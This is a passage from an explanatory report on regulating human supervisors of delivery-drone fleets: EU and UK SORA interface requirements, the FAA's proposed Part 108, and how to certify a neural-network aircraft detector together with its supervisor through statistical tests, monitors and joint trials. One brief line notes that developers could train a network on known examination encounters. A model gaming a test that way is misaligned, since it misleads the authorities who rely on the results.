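|---|---|---|
| I | None required | – |
| II and III | Inspection or analysis | Clarity, confusion, fatigue and errors |
| IV and V | Demonstration or simulation | The same |
| VI | Demonstration or simulation | The same, plus workload in normal and emergency situations, how well and how quickly emergency procedures work, and the priority of alarms |

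At SAIL II and III, an expert could check the screens against a checklist without anyone using them. At SAIL IV, the evaluator has to demonstrate the interface either in real use or in a simulation, and justify that any simulation is realistic. Such a trial could reveal that people overlook a silent message like the one the Watchkeeper's crew missed. But the objective itself does not specify how many people must take part, what must go wrong during the trial, or how many of them must handle it successfully.

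The three extra appraisals at SAIL VI relate most closely to the problems described in earlier sections. The UK CAA's *OSO 20* guidance explains that several failures in an emergency can set off several alarms, which may keep the pilot from working out the right response. Less important alarms may then have to give way to more important ones, whereas at Nogales the same tone sounded for every fault.

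A drone as large as the Predator B, which has a wingspan of just over 20 metres, could still fall below SAIL VI, where the explicit requirement to analyse alarm priority begins. Over land with no more than five people per square kilometre, the UK table puts such a drone in ground risk class 6, which means SAIL V unless the airspace is very busy. Border patrols fall outside these rules, and the type certificate that EASA requires at SAIL V would probably bring further scrutiny. A careful evaluator might also have objected to a single alarm tone at any SAIL, because the interface must never confuse the crew.

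Limiting these appraisals to SAIL VI keeps costs down for low-risk flights. A farmer who flies one drone over an empty field doesn't need a workload study. But a supervisor's workload barely depends on how many people live below. One person supervising 20 drones over farmland can face the same 10-minute queue as one supervising 20 over a city, even though the farmland operation has a much lower SAIL. The lower ground risk justifies accepting more failures, but a regulator can't judge from it whether the supervisor can do the job.

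The EU and the UK also differ on who evaluates the interface. EASA makes #20 the designer's task. At SAIL II and III the designer issues a statement of compliance. At SAIL IV EASA issues a design verification report, and at SAIL V and VI it issues a type certificate. The designer may know the equipment well but never see the delivery company's control room at night. In the UK, the applicant is responsible but can rely on a certificate the CAA has granted for the drone, called a SAIL mark. The applicant must still show that the interface suits the intended operation, perhaps with a report explaining why it chose that interface.

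### Flying hours as evidence

Organisations can meet some of these requirements by flying many hours without losing control. EASA sets a minimum of 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that the rate of loss of control is below one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000 flight hours, respectively. The flights must cover the full range of conditions the organisation intends to fly in, with the same procedures and crew training.

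An organisation can also earn permission for riskier operations by completing successful ones. In EASA's example, an organisation with a SAIL II authorisation flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, it could move to SAIL III and fly over areas with up to 5,000, if everything else stays the same.

Of the evidence that SORA accepts at low SAILs, these hours come closest to testing people and software together in real work. In both the EU and the UK, 3,000 hours can satisfy #20 at the low level that SAIL III requires. However, they provide very little evidence about the supervisor. With 20 drones in the air, the delivery service would finish 3,000 flight hours in 150 hours at the desk, or about a month of one person's shifts. If each drone needs rescuing once per 1,000 flight hours, as in the earlier risk calculation, the supervisor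 would perform about three rescues.

| Supervisor fails at | Expected losses in 3,000 hours | Chance of finishing without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rescue in 10 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 rescue in 2 | 1.5 | 22% |
| every rescue | 3 | 5% |

If the drones need one rescue per 1,000 hours, a service whose supervisor fails at half of all rescues would still pass more than one time in five. Even without a supervisor, these drones would lose control only once per 1,000 hours, which is roughly the rate these hours support. This may be acceptable for SAIL III as a whole, since bystanders care about the combined rate and not about who prevented the crash. But passing is weak evidence that the interface is good.

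The UK definition of loss of control includes cases in which an automatic failsafe starts, even if the drone stays inside its permitted area. On a strict reading, one ground station fault that sent all 20 drones into their lost-link programs could count as 20 losses of control and end the run of hours without one, even if every drone landed safely.

Deliberately causing faults in tests would produce more rescues in less time. EASA notes that such tests may help show compliance on system safety, the radio link and #18, but its current text does not include them because authorities are still working out how to run them. For now, organisations can propose them case by case. EASA's examples leave out #20, although staged faults would directly test whether people notice and understand an alarm.

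The UK also accepts flying hours for #20 at SAIL IV. EASA's general rule stops at SAIL III, although a heading under #16 still allows them up to SAIL IV. If the pattern continued, SAIL IV would take 30,000 hours, or 1,500 at the delivery desk.

### Permission to supervise several drones

SORA can cover one drone or many. EASA's updated authorisation form has fields for whether a remote pilot may control several drones at once and the maximum number. An organisation can also have a pool of pilots share the drones, an arrangement called m:N. For drones that fly relative to each other, such as those in light shows, EASA recommends looking for failures that could affect them all.

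None of the objectives on human error includes a method for setting the maximum number of drones per supervisor, so the organisation has to propose a number and the national authority must judge it. For the delivery service, the fan-out formula would give 40 drones, the 70% cap would give 28, and the version with radio calls and shared tasks would give 14. The authority's choice among these methods would affect the supervisor more than most of the 17 objectives would.

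In the UK, the delivery company needs more than a standard application. The CAA lists flights in which one person controls several drones among those that need an additional application or a policy it has not yet released, and it tells companies to contact it before they start.

### ICAO's remote pilot licence

ICAO's standard for a remote pilot licence, which has applied since November 2022, is mainly for large drones that cross borders under instrument flight rules, among airliners and under air traffic control. A local parcel service would not need the licence. Candidates have to demonstrate skill as well as knowledge, so it resembles an ordinary pilot's licence more than a certificate for small drones does. ICAO does not issue licences itself, so the licence is available only in countries that write it into their own rules.

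### The US rules: a certificate, then perhaps none

Most commercial drone pilots in the US fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations. According to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, a law firm's summary, the FAA finalised the rule in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds and in 2021 allowed certain flights over people. Pilots need a remote pilot certificate, which requires a written knowledge test but no flight test. Without a waiver, they must keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time.

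A delivery service can't work within those limits. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, argues that a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" has made flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) possible but hard to expand. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine (FAA, 2025).

Part 108 would let companies make lower-risk flights under a permit, with limits on the drone's weight, the size of the fleet and the population below, according to *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) by the law firm DLA Piper. Riskier flights would need a certificate. To get one, companies would need to pass a thorough review, and they would have to set up a safety management system and a training programme, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*.

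The fact sheet describes two roles for certificate holders. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the organisation's overall safety and make sure staff have the right training. Flight coordinators would oversee flights directly and intervene when necessary, as the delivery supervisor does. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* reports that people could qualify as operations supervisors through training, experience or expertise.

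Pilot Institute also quotes the FAA's description of the operations supervisor as the "final authority" on safe operation. US aviation law traditionally uses that phrase for the pilot in command. The FAA would move this authority from the person flying to a manager who may have dozens of flights under way and not be watching any of them.

The flight coordinator would give high-level commands through a simplified interface. Woolpert's *Part 108*, a surveying company's blog post, explains that requiring little input is meant to reduce mental load, and adds that the proposal would limit duty time and require rest. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) says that if the automation fails, the person overseeing it will have very little control over the aircraft.

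Part 108's cap on fleet size for permit holders limits how much harm one company can do. It doesn't by itself limit each coordinator's workload, because a company could assign all its drones to one coordinator or divide them among five.

### The dispute over the missing pilot

The FAA's case rests on the aircraft, which it expects to fly mostly by themselves. DroneXL reports that they would therefore need special equipment for detect and avoid, strategic deconfliction (planning before take-off so that routes don't conflict) and conformance monitoring (checking that each drone keeps to its plan). In FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford compares the current situation to the Wild West and argues for holding vehicles to a common standard and then monitoring compliance. Under that approach, a pilot's certificate adds little if the operator does no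 piloting.

The objection is that the proposal removes a human backstop. The Coast Guard crew was able to restart the Altair's engine because it had an engine control and knew how to use it. A coordinator with a few buttons could not step in like that in a failure the designers had not foreseen. The FAA would not have tested the coordinator's knowledge either, and the company that trains coordinators would save money by giving each of them more drones.

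The defenders' best reply is that people could never be relied on to step in during fast emergencies, as the crossing example showed. More control can also do harm, as it did in the Watchkeeper crash. Part 107's written test has never measured whether someone can rescue a drone, so dropping it would lose little evidence about that skill.

The reply is convincing about the certificate but less so about the interface. A coordinator with four minutes to save a drone can do a lot of good if the interface has a command that fits the problem and the coordinator notices in time. Wing's pilots had a very simple interface, but most were slow to use it in their first trial. A company that removes the controls should have to show that the remaining buttons cover the emergencies that leave time for a person to act, and that ordinary coordinators press them in time.

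The proposal drew more than a million public comments, according to the Federal Register. DLA Piper (2025) explained in October that the FAA must consider every substantive comment and give reasoned answers to significant concerns. The FAA's notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* later reopened the comment period on right of way and electronic conspicuity (aircraft broadcasting their position so that others can detect them). The answers also affect the backstop, because a coordinator watching a map can't see an aircraft that isn't on it. The less often crewed aircraft broadcast, the more depends on the drone's own sensors.

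A presidential order called for a final rule by about spring 2026, but the FAA missed that date. On 3 December, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final text had been under federal review since 10 July, with a statutory deadline of 7 December. The roles and the certificate question could therefore still change. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, argues that the rule's safety design will determine whether the US leads in autonomous aviation.

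### Testing the person at work

The two systems differ most in what they would show about how a supervisor performs during a bad shift. Part 107 tests only the pilot's knowledge, in a written exam. Part 108, as proposed, would drop that exam and rely on the company's training and the drone's equipment. The FAA would review certificate holders before approving them, so it could ask to see coordinators handle failures, but the roles in its fact sheet do not require such a test.

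The European and British method goes further, and its requirements increase with the SAIL. At SAIL I and II, the regulator relies mostly on the company's statement that the crew are competent. At SAIL III, people have to test the coordination procedures in flight or simulation, and at SAIL IV the evaluator has to see the interface in use. At SAIL V, the authority verifies the crew's competencies, and at SAIL VI the evaluation covers workload and emergencies. Even at SAIL VI, the objectives do not include measuring a failure rate, for example with the 29 surprise rescues that would support a rate below 10%.

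At SAIL IV, the delivery company would have training records, duty logs, tested procedures and a demonstrated screen. These are useful, but they would not show a regulator whether the supervisor can find the one drone in real trouble when 20 send alerts at once.

Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring the three SAIL VI appraisals whenever one person supervises more than a few drones, whatever the SAIL. Companies flying one drone per pilot would pay nothing extra, and EASA's authorisation form already records how many drones each person supervises.

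## Certifying an AI function together with the person who supervises it

Those appraisals would show how a supervisor copes with the drones' automation. If part of that automation is a trained model, the authority also needs evidence about the model, and the usual evidence for airborne software is poorly suited to trained models.

Suppose the delivery drones use a camera and a neural network to detect other aircraft. A neural network is a program whose developers adjust millions of numbers until its outputs match labelled examples. When the network detects an aircraft on a conflicting path, ordinary software makes the drone descend and alerts the supervisor, who can override the descent.

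### Where traceable requirements run out

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, depends on traceability, which means that each requirement is linked to the code that fulfils it and each piece of code to a requirement. For example, if a drone must return home when its battery falls to 25%, a programmer writes a few lines of code, a reviewer compares them with the rule, and a tester runs them at battery levels above and below 25%. If some code serves no requirement, the developer has to justify it or remove it.

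A reviewer can't trace the requirement to detect a light aircraft 2 km away to any particular number in the network. Test coverage also stops being meaningful, because most networks do the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph of an empty sky would exercise nearly all the code.

In effect, the training images become the detailed requirements. If they include no gliders, nobody has required the network to detect them, and a reviewer won't notice the omission by reading the code. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise argues that a model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and learning process.

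Conventional safety assessments also assign failure rates only to hardware. For software, they rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors out, as EASA explains in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). A trained model makes some errors no matter how disciplined its developers are. EASA therefore proposes "learning assurance", which means showing that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on data outside its training set.

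The safety assessment then needs an estimate of how often the model will fail in service. Tests on fresh images give a starting point, and a simple, cautious formula adds a margin:

true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test encounters, and the bound holds with 95% confidence. If the network misses 2% of 1,000 encounters, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be almost 6%. With 10,000 encounters the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

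The bound applies to the average miss rate, and only if the test encounters have the same mix of conditions as the real ones. Suppose low sun shines into the camera in 4% of the test encounters, and the network misses half of those and no others. Its overall miss rate is 2%, but a drone flying west at sunset would miss half the aircraft it encountered. EASA asks developers to look for such weak regions within the operational design domain, the range of conditions the model was designed for. It also wants a monitor that detects when conditions leave that range, but acknowledges that this is much harder with images than with simple sensor readings.

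### EASA's levels and the supervisor's place in them

EASA sorts AI systems into levels according to how much authority the person keeps. The last column applies each level to the delivery service:

| Level | What the AI system does | The person's authority | At the delivery desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Marks nearby aircraft on the map |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Full | Suggests a descent |
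| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the person's direction | Full | Carries out a descent that the supervisor can check and stop |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself and can swap tasks with the person | Partial | Takes over some requests when the queue grows |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the person can override it after an alert | Limited | Escapes from traffic and alerts the supervisor |
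| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | Escapes from traffic with no supervisor on duty |

EASA's human factors objectives increase with the level. At 1A, EASA expects no change in how people work and applies the existing rules for interfaces. From 1B, the person needs clear, relevant and well-timed explanations, although EASA accepts that in an emergency the explanation may have to come afterwards. At 2A, the designers fix the division of tasks in advance, and the person must get feedback early enough to check or veto an action. At 2B, tasks can move between the person and the software during the flight, so both need a common picture of the situation. The software should also detect a poor decision by the person when time is short, and help correct it.

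Some objectives cover mistakes that AI may lead users to make, such as relying on it too much or assuming that it is handling a task that belongs to them. EASA recommends trials with as broad a range of users as possible. But these objectives, like SORA's objective on interfaces, set no limit on how often users may fail.

EASA's example of Level 3A is a person who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert, which is almost exactly the delivery supervisor's job. Level 2 would require the supervisor to be able to intervene in every decision or action. A supervisor who is busy half the time and has at most about 13 seconds to spare can't do that when a drone maneuvers to avoid traffic.

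A company might still argue for a lower level by claiming that the network only supplies information. The detector is the one trained part, and EASA leaves out tasks that other subsystems perform without machine learning when classifying a system. But nobody reads the detector's output before the drone acts on it, and EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

The choice matters because Issue 02 has objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. Under it, EASA will also initially refuse trained components at software levels A and B, the two most critical of aviation's five. A detector whose failure could contribute to a fatal mid-air collision might well fall into either level.

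### The state of the rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses.

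The first proposal is a general framework, and a second will adapt it to each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the date for the second, which was still to come in September. Drones depend on this second proposal. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the whole task, lists the EU's regulations on drone products, airworthiness and operations among those EASA intends to amend. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides for the agency, names two drone uses of AI that the delivery service would want: detect and avoid, and the detection of obstacles on a delivery pad.

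In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds guidance on Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic). This is the version that fits the delivery desk, but it is only proposed guidance, and EASA based its rulemaking task on Issue 02.

Industry is writing a matching standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. A joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on AI since 2019, beginning with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why developers can't rely on existing standards for AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for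 publication, while the committee's page at EUROCAE gave 31 December 2026. Neither body appears to have issued the final version. The standard covers aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning, which should include a drone's detector. It deals with how developers build and check the equipment, so separate evidence would still be needed about the supervisor.

The US has gone less far. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in July 2024, sets out principles and plans but no requirements for applicants to meet. The FAA acknowledges in the roadmap that aviation lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, whose headline adds that drones could help shape the policy. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of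 AI early and discuss a route to certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report on work done from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI for uses such as collision avoidance.

EASA's approach deals most directly with the person supervising the AI. EASA warns authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That is the right question to ask about a control desk with 20 drones, and researchers have proposed several ways to answer it.

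### Examining the machine like a pilot

Mary Cummings, who also studied how many drones one person can supervise, has proposed adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. Examiners license pilots by testing their performance, without needing to know how their brains work. The delivery drone's equivalent of an eye test could check whether its network detects an aircraft against cloud, and a flight test could check whether the drone gives way correctly and copes with a dead motor. EASA mentions "licensing" an AI agent as one possible way to reduce the risk that remains when developers can't fully explain a model.

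A practical examination tests the whole drone, so it could reveal an autopilot that descends too slowly as well as a network that misses aircraft. It also avoids the traceability problem, since the examiner only needs to see what the drone does.

A short examination is less reliable for a network than for a person because the examiner can take less for granted. Someone who spots a white aircraft against a blue sky will also spot a red one, but a network might not. Suppose the examination had 40 encounters and a 75% pass mark, like the EU's online exam for people who fly light drones. A network that missed 15% of aircraft would pass 97% of the time. Even with a pass mark of 40 out of 40, a network that missed 5% would pass about one time in eight.

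Supporters can reply that a machine's examination need not be short. A network can be tested on thousands of simulated encounters overnight, and one result covers every identical copy. This is a good answer as long as the examiner keeps the encounters secret and renews them, because developers could otherwise train the network on them. Identical copies also share every weakness, so all 20 drones would have the same trouble at sunset.

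A licence might also suggest that the machine has taken over a pilot's responsibilities. The Air Current reports that the FAA's roadmap emphasises treating AI as a tool, not a human. An authority can use the examination to test the machine without granting it a licence.

### Scoring the machine on a checklist

Erik Blasch, who described the gap between separate approvals for people and machines, also worked on the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which adapts the standards that US intelligence agencies apply to analysts' reports. Evaluators rate an AI system on nine criteria, including how accurate its output is and how well it identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty and covers alternatives.

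With a scorecard, evaluators would catch a detector with poorly documented training images, or a map that shows doubtful and certain detections the same way. The scorecard is much less useful for judging whether the drone will avoid the next aircraft. If evaluators scored each of the nine criteria from 0 to 3 and added the scores, a detector with 0 for accuracy and 3 for everything else would get 24 out of 27, or 89%. The criteria also come from work in which people have time to read. An intelligence officer may welcome a discussion of alternatives, but a supervisor with a few seconds to act needs one clear instruction.

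Supporters of the scorecard can answer that nobody has to add up the points, because an authority could set a minimum for each criterion instead. The list also gives engineers, pilots and regulators a shared set of questions, so it can expose missing evidence early in a project, before anyone pays for flight tests, although accuracy still has to be measured.

### Proving the decisions and bounding them

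The kind of exhaustive checking that Fisher and colleagues used could prove that the drone always descends when its software registers a conflict. A runtime monitor could then keep the descent within safe limits. EASA's concept paper supports a similar arrangement, in which a monitor switches off the AI and a conventional backup takes over.

Neither method helps when the network misses the aircraft. A geofence monitor works because the developers can store the fence's position in advance, but nobody can do that for all aircraft. A monitor for missed aircraft needs a second source of position data, such as a radio receiver that picks up the positions many aircraft broadcast.

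Suppose 80% of the aircraft in the area broadcast their position, and the network misses 2% of all aircraft. If the network's misses were independent of whether an aircraft broadcasts, 0.2 × 0.02, or one aircraft in 250, would neither broadcast nor be detected by the network. But the aircraft that don't broadcast may include more gliders, which are also hard to see. If the network misses 5% of the aircraft that don't broadcast, the share rises to one in 100. EASA asks applicants who rely on duplicate components to check that the components' errors are uncorrelated.

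Proofs and monitors reduce how much the company has to establish by testing. Once it has proved the decision rules correct and set monitors to enforce the limits, it can focus its tests on how well the sensors detect aircraft. But the proof doesn't cover the supervisor, who can still override a correct descent.

### Testing the person and the machine together

Only a joint test reveals failures such as an unnecessary override. For example, when the network detects a glider, the drone may begin to descend, but the supervisor's map shows only aircraft that broadcast their position, so the glider isn't on it. The supervisor sees no reason for the descent and orders the drone back up. This could happen even if the network, the map and the supervisor had each passed a separate test.

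Testing the person and machine together measures the failure rate that matters, but it is slow. To support a claim that the pair fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, the company would need 2,995 staged encounters without a failure. With one surprise encounter per shift and 250 shifts a year, this would take one desk about 12 years.

It is best to split the claim in two, as in the earlier risk calculation. Simulation can measure how often the AI fails over thousands of encounters, and joint trials with a few dozen people can measure how often supervisors then fail. The trials have to use this AI's actual failures, because a supervisor's chance of catching a failure depends on how it appears at the desk. If the screen shows nothing when the network misses an aircraft, the company shouldn't count the supervisor as a safeguard against missed aircraft.

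### An evidence plan for the delivery service

Each of these methods covers something the others miss, so the company needs a sequence of tests. The thresholds below are examples, and an authority would have to agree to them.

| Step | What the company tests | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI alone | Missed aircraft, needless alerts, wrong manoeuvres | Fewer than 1 aircraft in 100 missed in each combination of conditions | Says nothing about people |
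| 2. Interface | Whether people understand each alert | 12 people identify the right drone and the right problem | Finds common flaws only |
| 3. Supervisor's skills | Each person, at the real desk with the current software | Individual pass before working alone | Candidates expect trouble |
| 4. Joint trials | Supervisor, AI and 20 simulated drones, with unannounced AI failures | 29 people surprised once each, with no failures | Covers only the failures someone staged |
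| 5. Service | The real operation | Agreed limits on missed aircraft and slow responses | Finds problems after they start |

In the first step, the company might combine three kinds of light, two backgrounds (sky and ground) and two directions of approach, which makes 12 combinations. Each combination needs 299 encounters without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%, for a total of 3,588. If the company wants 95% confidence that all 12 claims are true, it needs 546 encounters for each, or 6,552. Most would be simulated, so the company should also fly a sample with a real aircraft and check that the results agree. If the network fails only in low sun, the company can exclude low sun from the approved conditions.

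Twelve people are enough for the second step because its purpose is to find bad design. If an alert would confuse one person in four, a trial with 12 people has a 97% chance of including at least one who is confused. A trial this small can't show that confusion is rare, however.

For the third step, EASA's concept paper proposes that licences and certificates take account of AI, and that training include what to do when a monitor reports conditions outside the model's design domain. The delivery supervisor should have to show that they can respond correctly and that they understand what the network can't detect. Testing each person would also identify the occasional supervisor who performs much worse than the others.

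The fourth step needs to include more than one kind of failure. The camera could go blind and report it, the drone could descend to avoid an aircraft that isn't there, or it could turn the wrong way. Even 29 successes in a row would support a failure rate below 10% only for that mixture of failures. They would show much less about any single kind, since 11 successes in a row support only a rate below 24%. Few companies employ 29 supervisors, so companies that use the same desk and software might have to pool their trials.

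Once the service is running, the company can compare the network's detections with recorded broadcasts from passing aircraft. EASA asks applicants to define the metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods beforehand. The company might review every 500 aircraft that pass within 2 km and investigate if the network missed 11 or more. With a true miss rate of 1%, about 1% of reviews would trigger a needless investigation. If the rate had risen to 3%, 88% of reviews would detect the increase. The comparison can't include aircraft that don't broadcast, so the company would still need occasional test flights with a glider.

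### Findings that would cut the number of drones

Before the tests begin, the authority should decide how the results will determine the number of drones each supervisor may control. Otherwise the company has a strong incentive to treat a bad result as a training problem.

Needless alerts are the simplest case. Without them, the 70% cap on a supervisor's busy time allows 28 drones. If each needless alert takes 30 seconds, one per drone per hour reduces the limit to 21, and two reduce it to 16. Even before trials with supervisors, testing how often the AI raises needless alerts could therefore lower the number of drones allowed.

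Failures that strike many drones at once can cut it further. If the company decides that no drone may fly for more than two minutes without a working detector, the limit is:

drones per supervisor = time allowed / (time per decision × share of drones affected)

Suppose low sun blinds 40% of the cameras at once and each decision takes 30 seconds. The limit is then 120 / (30 × 0.4), or 10 drones. If surprised supervisors need 45 seconds, the limit falls to six. The company could avoid this by having drones with blind cameras land at approved spots without waiting for the supervisor. It could also stop westbound flights around sunset.

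The clearest evidence would come from running the joint trials with two fleet sizes. Suppose none of 29 supervisors fails with 10 drones, and five of another 29 fail with 20. The first result supports a failure rate below 10%. The second is consistent with a rate as high as about 33%, so the authority should approve 10. If the company thinks its 20-drone group was unlucky, it would need another trial to show that 20 is acceptable.

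### When a change should reopen the approval

EASA's guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval. A retrained network is therefore a new model, and the concept paper acknowledges that authorities may need new criteria for classifying such changes. A sensible rule is to repeat every test whose result the change could alter:

| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | 1, and also 3 and 4 if its alerts or manoeuvres differ noticeably |
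| New alarm sound or screen layout | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Evening or night shifts added | 1 for the new light conditions, 4 at the new hours |
| More drones per supervisor | 4 |
| New supervisor | 3 |
| Correction to unrelated conventional software | Ordinary software tests only |

The first step is still necessary after retraining, even if the overall miss rate improves. Suppose an update halves that rate from 1% to 0.5% but quadruples the miss rate at dusk, when a tenth of the encounters take place, from 1% to 4%. The overall figure would not show the increase at dusk.

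An improved network can also make the supervisor worse at catching failures. If the old network fails in one encounter in 100 and the supervisor misses one failure in 10, both fail in one encounter in 1,000. Suppose the new network fails half as often, but supervisors see so few failures that they now miss one in five. The joint failure rate is still one in 1,000. Only new trials of the network and supervisor together, or careful monitoring over a long period, would show that the update had not reduced it.

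A change in shift pattern can affect both the person and the machine. Moving from day shifts to evenings makes supervisors more tired and puts more flights in low sun and darkness. The authority should reopen the approval whenever the company schedules work at hours the trials didn't cover, or for more nights in a row than they covered. Moving the start of a day shift by half an hour shouldn't be a reason to reopen it.

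Repeating the trials could delay updates that fix safety problems, since a company facing months of tests may put off a useful correction. The authority could let the company install an urgent fix once the fix passes the first step, but limit each supervisor to 10 drones until the joint trials are complete. This limit would give the company a reason to finish the trials quickly. The authority should also apply it temporarily if the monitoring results drift, because air traffic can change even when the software and the shifts do not, for instance when a gliding club opens near the route.
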